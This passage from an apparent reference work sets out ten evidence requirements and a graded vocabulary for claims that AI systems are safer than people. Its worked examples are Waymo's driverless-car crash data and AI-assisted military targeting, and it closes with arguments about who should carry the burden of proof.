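1. Fix the people, task and harm to compare before seeing the AI's results. Otherwise analysts can choose whichever combination flatters the system, and the conflicting results for Cruise show how much the choice matters. A reviewer should ask for a dated plan, held by someone outside the organisation, and a list of later changes.

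2. Count harm the same way on both sides. Otherwise the gap between two counting methods can look like an effect of AI. A reviewer should ask for the counting rules, and for a sample of cases from both sides that people classified without knowing which ones involved AI.

3. Publish exposure for both sides in the same units. A bare count of harms can fall because a system was used less, or rise because it was used more. For cars, the evidence is mileage by month, place and type of road. For strikes, it is a log, made at the time, of every strike and what AI contributed to it.

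4. Show the ratio under every defensible baseline. This prevents a sponsor from presenting one side of a dispute as settled, or averaging two figures into one that nobody believes. A reviewer should ask which baselines the analyst rejected, and why.

5. State the rules for deciding who was a civilian and who caused the harm. A difference in definitions can otherwise pass for a difference in safety. The evidence is a written list of presumptions, with the number of deaths that each one adds or removes.

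6. Estimate the capture fraction for each side and each severity of harm. Without it, harm that nobody recorded looks like harm that never happened. A reviewer should ask for a check against a second source from the same place and period, because a fraction from another war or another year may not apply.

7. Give the break-even factor, calculated at the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. A narrow interval can make a biased figure look certain. Next to the factor, the report should give the largest error that anyone has documented in similar records, so that readers can see whether an error of that size would reverse the claim.

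8. Declare the interests of everyone who collected, classified or paid for the data. Small judgements can all lean the same way without anyone lying. A reviewer should find out who wrote the case descriptions, who employed them, and whether a sponsor could have blocked publication.

9. Open individual cases to outsiders. Critics could test the Gaza survey team by team, but nobody could check Tesla's averages that way. The best evidence is that someone unconnected with the sponsor has reproduced the result. Publishers should still remove details that could identify witnesses, in line with OHCHR's rules on confidentiality.

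10. Set a date for revision. Official counts can grow for years, as the coalition's did in Iraq and Syria, and an AI system may change several times a year. The report should name the date, the events that would bring it forward, and the reasons for any earlier changes to the figures.

A study that omits its revision date may still be right, but omitting exposure data is more serious because it leaves no rate to compare. Counting harms by AI and by people with different methods is also serious, because the ratio means little until someone corrects for the difference.

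### Wording that matches the evidence

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence about driverless cars. Regulatory monitoring shows what happens in operation, and incident reports help detect safety problems, but studies that relate harm to exposure give stronger evidence for comparing the cars with people. The grades below are also part of this reference's synthesis, and they extend that distinction to the words a claimant may use.

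| Wording | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Shown safer than" | Matched counting and exposure; a ratio below 1 under every defensible baseline, even at the unfavourable end of the interval; a break-even factor larger than any documented error; cases that outsiders have checked | Waymo, police-reportable crashes in four urban areas combined |
| "Probably safer than" | The same matching and a ratio below 1 under every defensible baseline, but chance or a documented error could bring it to 1 | Waymo, the same crashes in San Francisco alone |
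| "Safer than, if" a stated assumption holds | Known exposure, with defensible baselines on both sides of 1 | The invented conflict, if the register missed more than 17% of deaths from human-planned strikes |
| "Did better on a test than" | The same cases and scoring for both, but no measurement of harm in real use | The best language model and ten internists answering the same medical cases |
| "No difference shown" | Matched counting and exposure, but too few harms to tell | Waymo in Austin, with two crashes |
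| "No comparison possible" | Exposure is missing, or nobody knows which tasks used AI | American strikes that Maven may have assisted |

At every grade, the claimant should name the people, the harm, the place and the period. "Safer than human drivers in San Francisco" is incomplete if the evidence covers only minor crashes. Critics who claim that an AI is "more dangerous than" people should use the same scale with the ratios reversed.

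Choosing between "shown" and "probably" takes some judgement, because an error documented in one set of records may not exist in another. In San Francisco, for example, Waymo had 25 reportable crashes and a ratio of 0.65, with an interval from about 0.44 to 0.96. If sampling error were the only concern, this would count as "shown", because the whole interval is below 1. But the correction of 1.24 implied by Jang's classifications raises the top of the interval to about 1.19.

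### A driving claim and a targeting claim

The claim about driving is that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four areas. It specifies the harm, the comparison group and the places. Mileage is public for both Waymo and human drivers. Two of the IIHS researchers had read crash descriptions in a similar way for Google's cars in 2017, so they didn't invent the approach to fit these results. They added a "maybe" category but counted those cases against Waymo.

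At the unfavourable end of the interval, the break-even factor is 2.5, about twice Jang's correction. Applying the correction there gives a ratio of about 0.5. Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, also favour Waymo.

The study couldn't match the cars and people by time of day or speed limit, and the crash descriptions came from the companies. It is also becoming dated, since it covers only 50 million of the 271 million driverless miles Waymo had completed by June 2026. None of these limitations seems large enough to reverse the result, so "shown safer than" is fair for reportable crashes on ordinary roads in those areas, taken together. For deaths, the right wording is still "no difference shown", because Waymo has driven too few miles.

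The targeting claim is based on Cameron Stanley's statement to Congress that combining people and AI should limit harm to civilians. As an aim, this needs no baseline. A claim about results would be that AI-assisted strikes kill fewer civilians than strikes that people plan alone. That claim fails most of the ten requirements, but failing the third is enough to decide its grade. The two kinds of strike can't be compared because the Pentagon has published only a total for targets struck in Iran. It hasn't published how many of those strikes used AI, or how many civilians were killed in strikes with and without AI.

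The opposite claim, that AI made American strikes deadlier, gets the same grade. The Somalia figures compare two periods, and nobody outside the military knows which strikes in the later period used Maven.

A log of which strikes used AI would help even if the death tolls stayed in dispute, because analysts could divide each rival count by a known number of strikes and show which assumptions make AI look safer. To support the claim that AI is "probably safer than" people, the military would also need to investigate strikes with and without AI in the same way, and have enough similar strikes without AI for comparison.

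### When the claimant holds the data

Outsiders can't enforce these requirements. Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, and it does so voluntarily. Companies with poor records have less reason to publish theirs, so the published results may make the industry look safer than it is.

A regulator can reduce the influence of the company making the safety claim by collecting the same data from everyone, as NHTSA does for crashes but not for mileage. Insurers can provide a check because they receive insurance claims whether or not a company reports a crash. Neither removes the company's influence entirely, because companies write the reports that NHTSA receives, and Swiss Re worked with Waymo on its study.

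Armed forces have a stronger reason to withhold data. Details of a strike can expose an informant or reveal what a drone can see, but totals are less sensitive. The American government published totals for its counterterrorism strikes in 2016, and could publish separate totals for strikes with and without AI, perhaps after a delay.

When details must stay secret, investigators with clearance can examine the files and publish their findings. After a mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, the Air Force's inspector general told reporters that the causes included confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as supporting an existing belief. Margulies also cites the finding that a lack of high-resolution video contributed. But an investigator from the same service isn't independent, so a body outside the chain of command should check the comparison.

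UN staff have also shared casualty records directly with warring parties. In Afghanistan, according to OHCHR, this led to revisions of the lists of places that forces must not strike. Such exchanges could help the UN and the warring parties match deaths with particular strikes without publishing sensitive details.

There may be good reasons to keep evidence secret, but readers still can't give credit for evidence they haven't seen. If only an investigator cleared to see the cases has checked them, the strongest claim a paper can reasonably make is that the AI is "probably safer than" people.

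### Does strict proof cost lives?

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known argument against waiting in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for RAND. They modelled hundreds of possible futures to compare allowing automated vehicles onto the roads when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Vehicles that are slightly safer than people save lives from the start, and developers can improve them faster with experience on real roads.

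The argument is persuasive about where to set the threshold, but it helps less in deciding whether a vehicle has reached it, because the model assumes that the vehicles are 10% safer. The Law Commissions quote a figure of 8.8 billion miles from an earlier RAND report, Kalra and Susan Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). That is the distance needed to estimate a death rate to within 20%. Showing that vehicles cause 20% fewer deaths than people would take about 11 billion miles. Showing a 10% reduction would take at least four times as many, or more than 160 times what Waymo had driven by June 2026.

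Suppose automated vehicles took over a tenth of American driving, on which people would otherwise cause about 3,600 deaths a year. Vehicles that were 10% safer than people would prevent 360 of those deaths, and vehicles 10% more dangerous would add 360. If the evidence made both equally likely, starting early would save no lives on average, except by helping the vehicles improve faster. That benefit has to be weighed against the risk of a backlash. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, involving an Uber test vehicle in 2018 and later a Cruise robotaxi, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes.

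Starting with a small deployment avoids much of this dilemma. Over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study, human drivers would have been involved in about one fatal crash. If Waymo's cars had been twice as deadly as human drivers, the expected result would have been about one more. Those miles were still enough to show a large reduction in injury crashes, with a ratio of 0.19 and an interval from 0.11 to 0.32. A regulator can therefore ask for modest evidence before a small deployment and much stronger evidence before a large one.

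Delay is also a limited problem because most of the ten requirements concern publication, and a company that already has its mileage and crash records can release them while its cars keep running. RAVE's preference for conservative methods is more serious, since an estimate that deliberately understates safety could keep a useful system off the road. Regulators should see the best estimate alongside the conservative one.

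The case for a limited start is weaker for targeting. A trial able to detect a halving in the share of strikes that harm civilians would include about 290 strikes with AI. If the AI instead doubled the risk from one in seven, about 83 of those strikes would harm civilians instead of 41. That is a lot of harm to risk for information, and it would fall on people who never agreed to the experiment. A tool that only warns a crew about approaching civilians should face less strict requirements, because its likely failures are less dangerous than those of software that proposes targets.

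### Who should carry the burden of proof

The argument for putting the burden of proof on the claimant is that a developer or army chooses to make the claim, benefits if people believe it, and can usually produce the evidence at lower cost than anyone else. The people at risk often have no access to the records. Germany's ethics commission took this approach to licensing automated driving.

An objection to this rule is that it protects whatever people already do. Human drivers never had to prove that they were safe enough as a group, despite the number of people they kill. An army could reject a useful warning system for lack of proof while its crews kept making the mistakes the system was designed to catch. The test can also favour one side. *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026) describes a common view that automated vehicles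 are safe enough once they are safer than human drivers, but notes that applying it raises several difficulties, including choosing an appropriate human comparison.

These arguments concern two decisions, whether to accept a claim about safety and whether to allow a system to be used. Anyone who claims that AI is safer or more dangerous than people should have to prove it. A trial can go ahead on weaker evidence if it is small, the likely harm is limited, and the operator agrees in advance to publish the results and stop if they are bad. Anyone who wants to block such a trial should have to explain what additional harm they expect.

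For targeting, the burden of proof should fall more heavily on the armed force, which plans the strikes and controls the only records that could show which ones used AI. If it keeps no such records or refuses to let anyone examine them, critics may be unable to prove that AI increased civilian deaths, and that shouldn't count as evidence that the system is safe.
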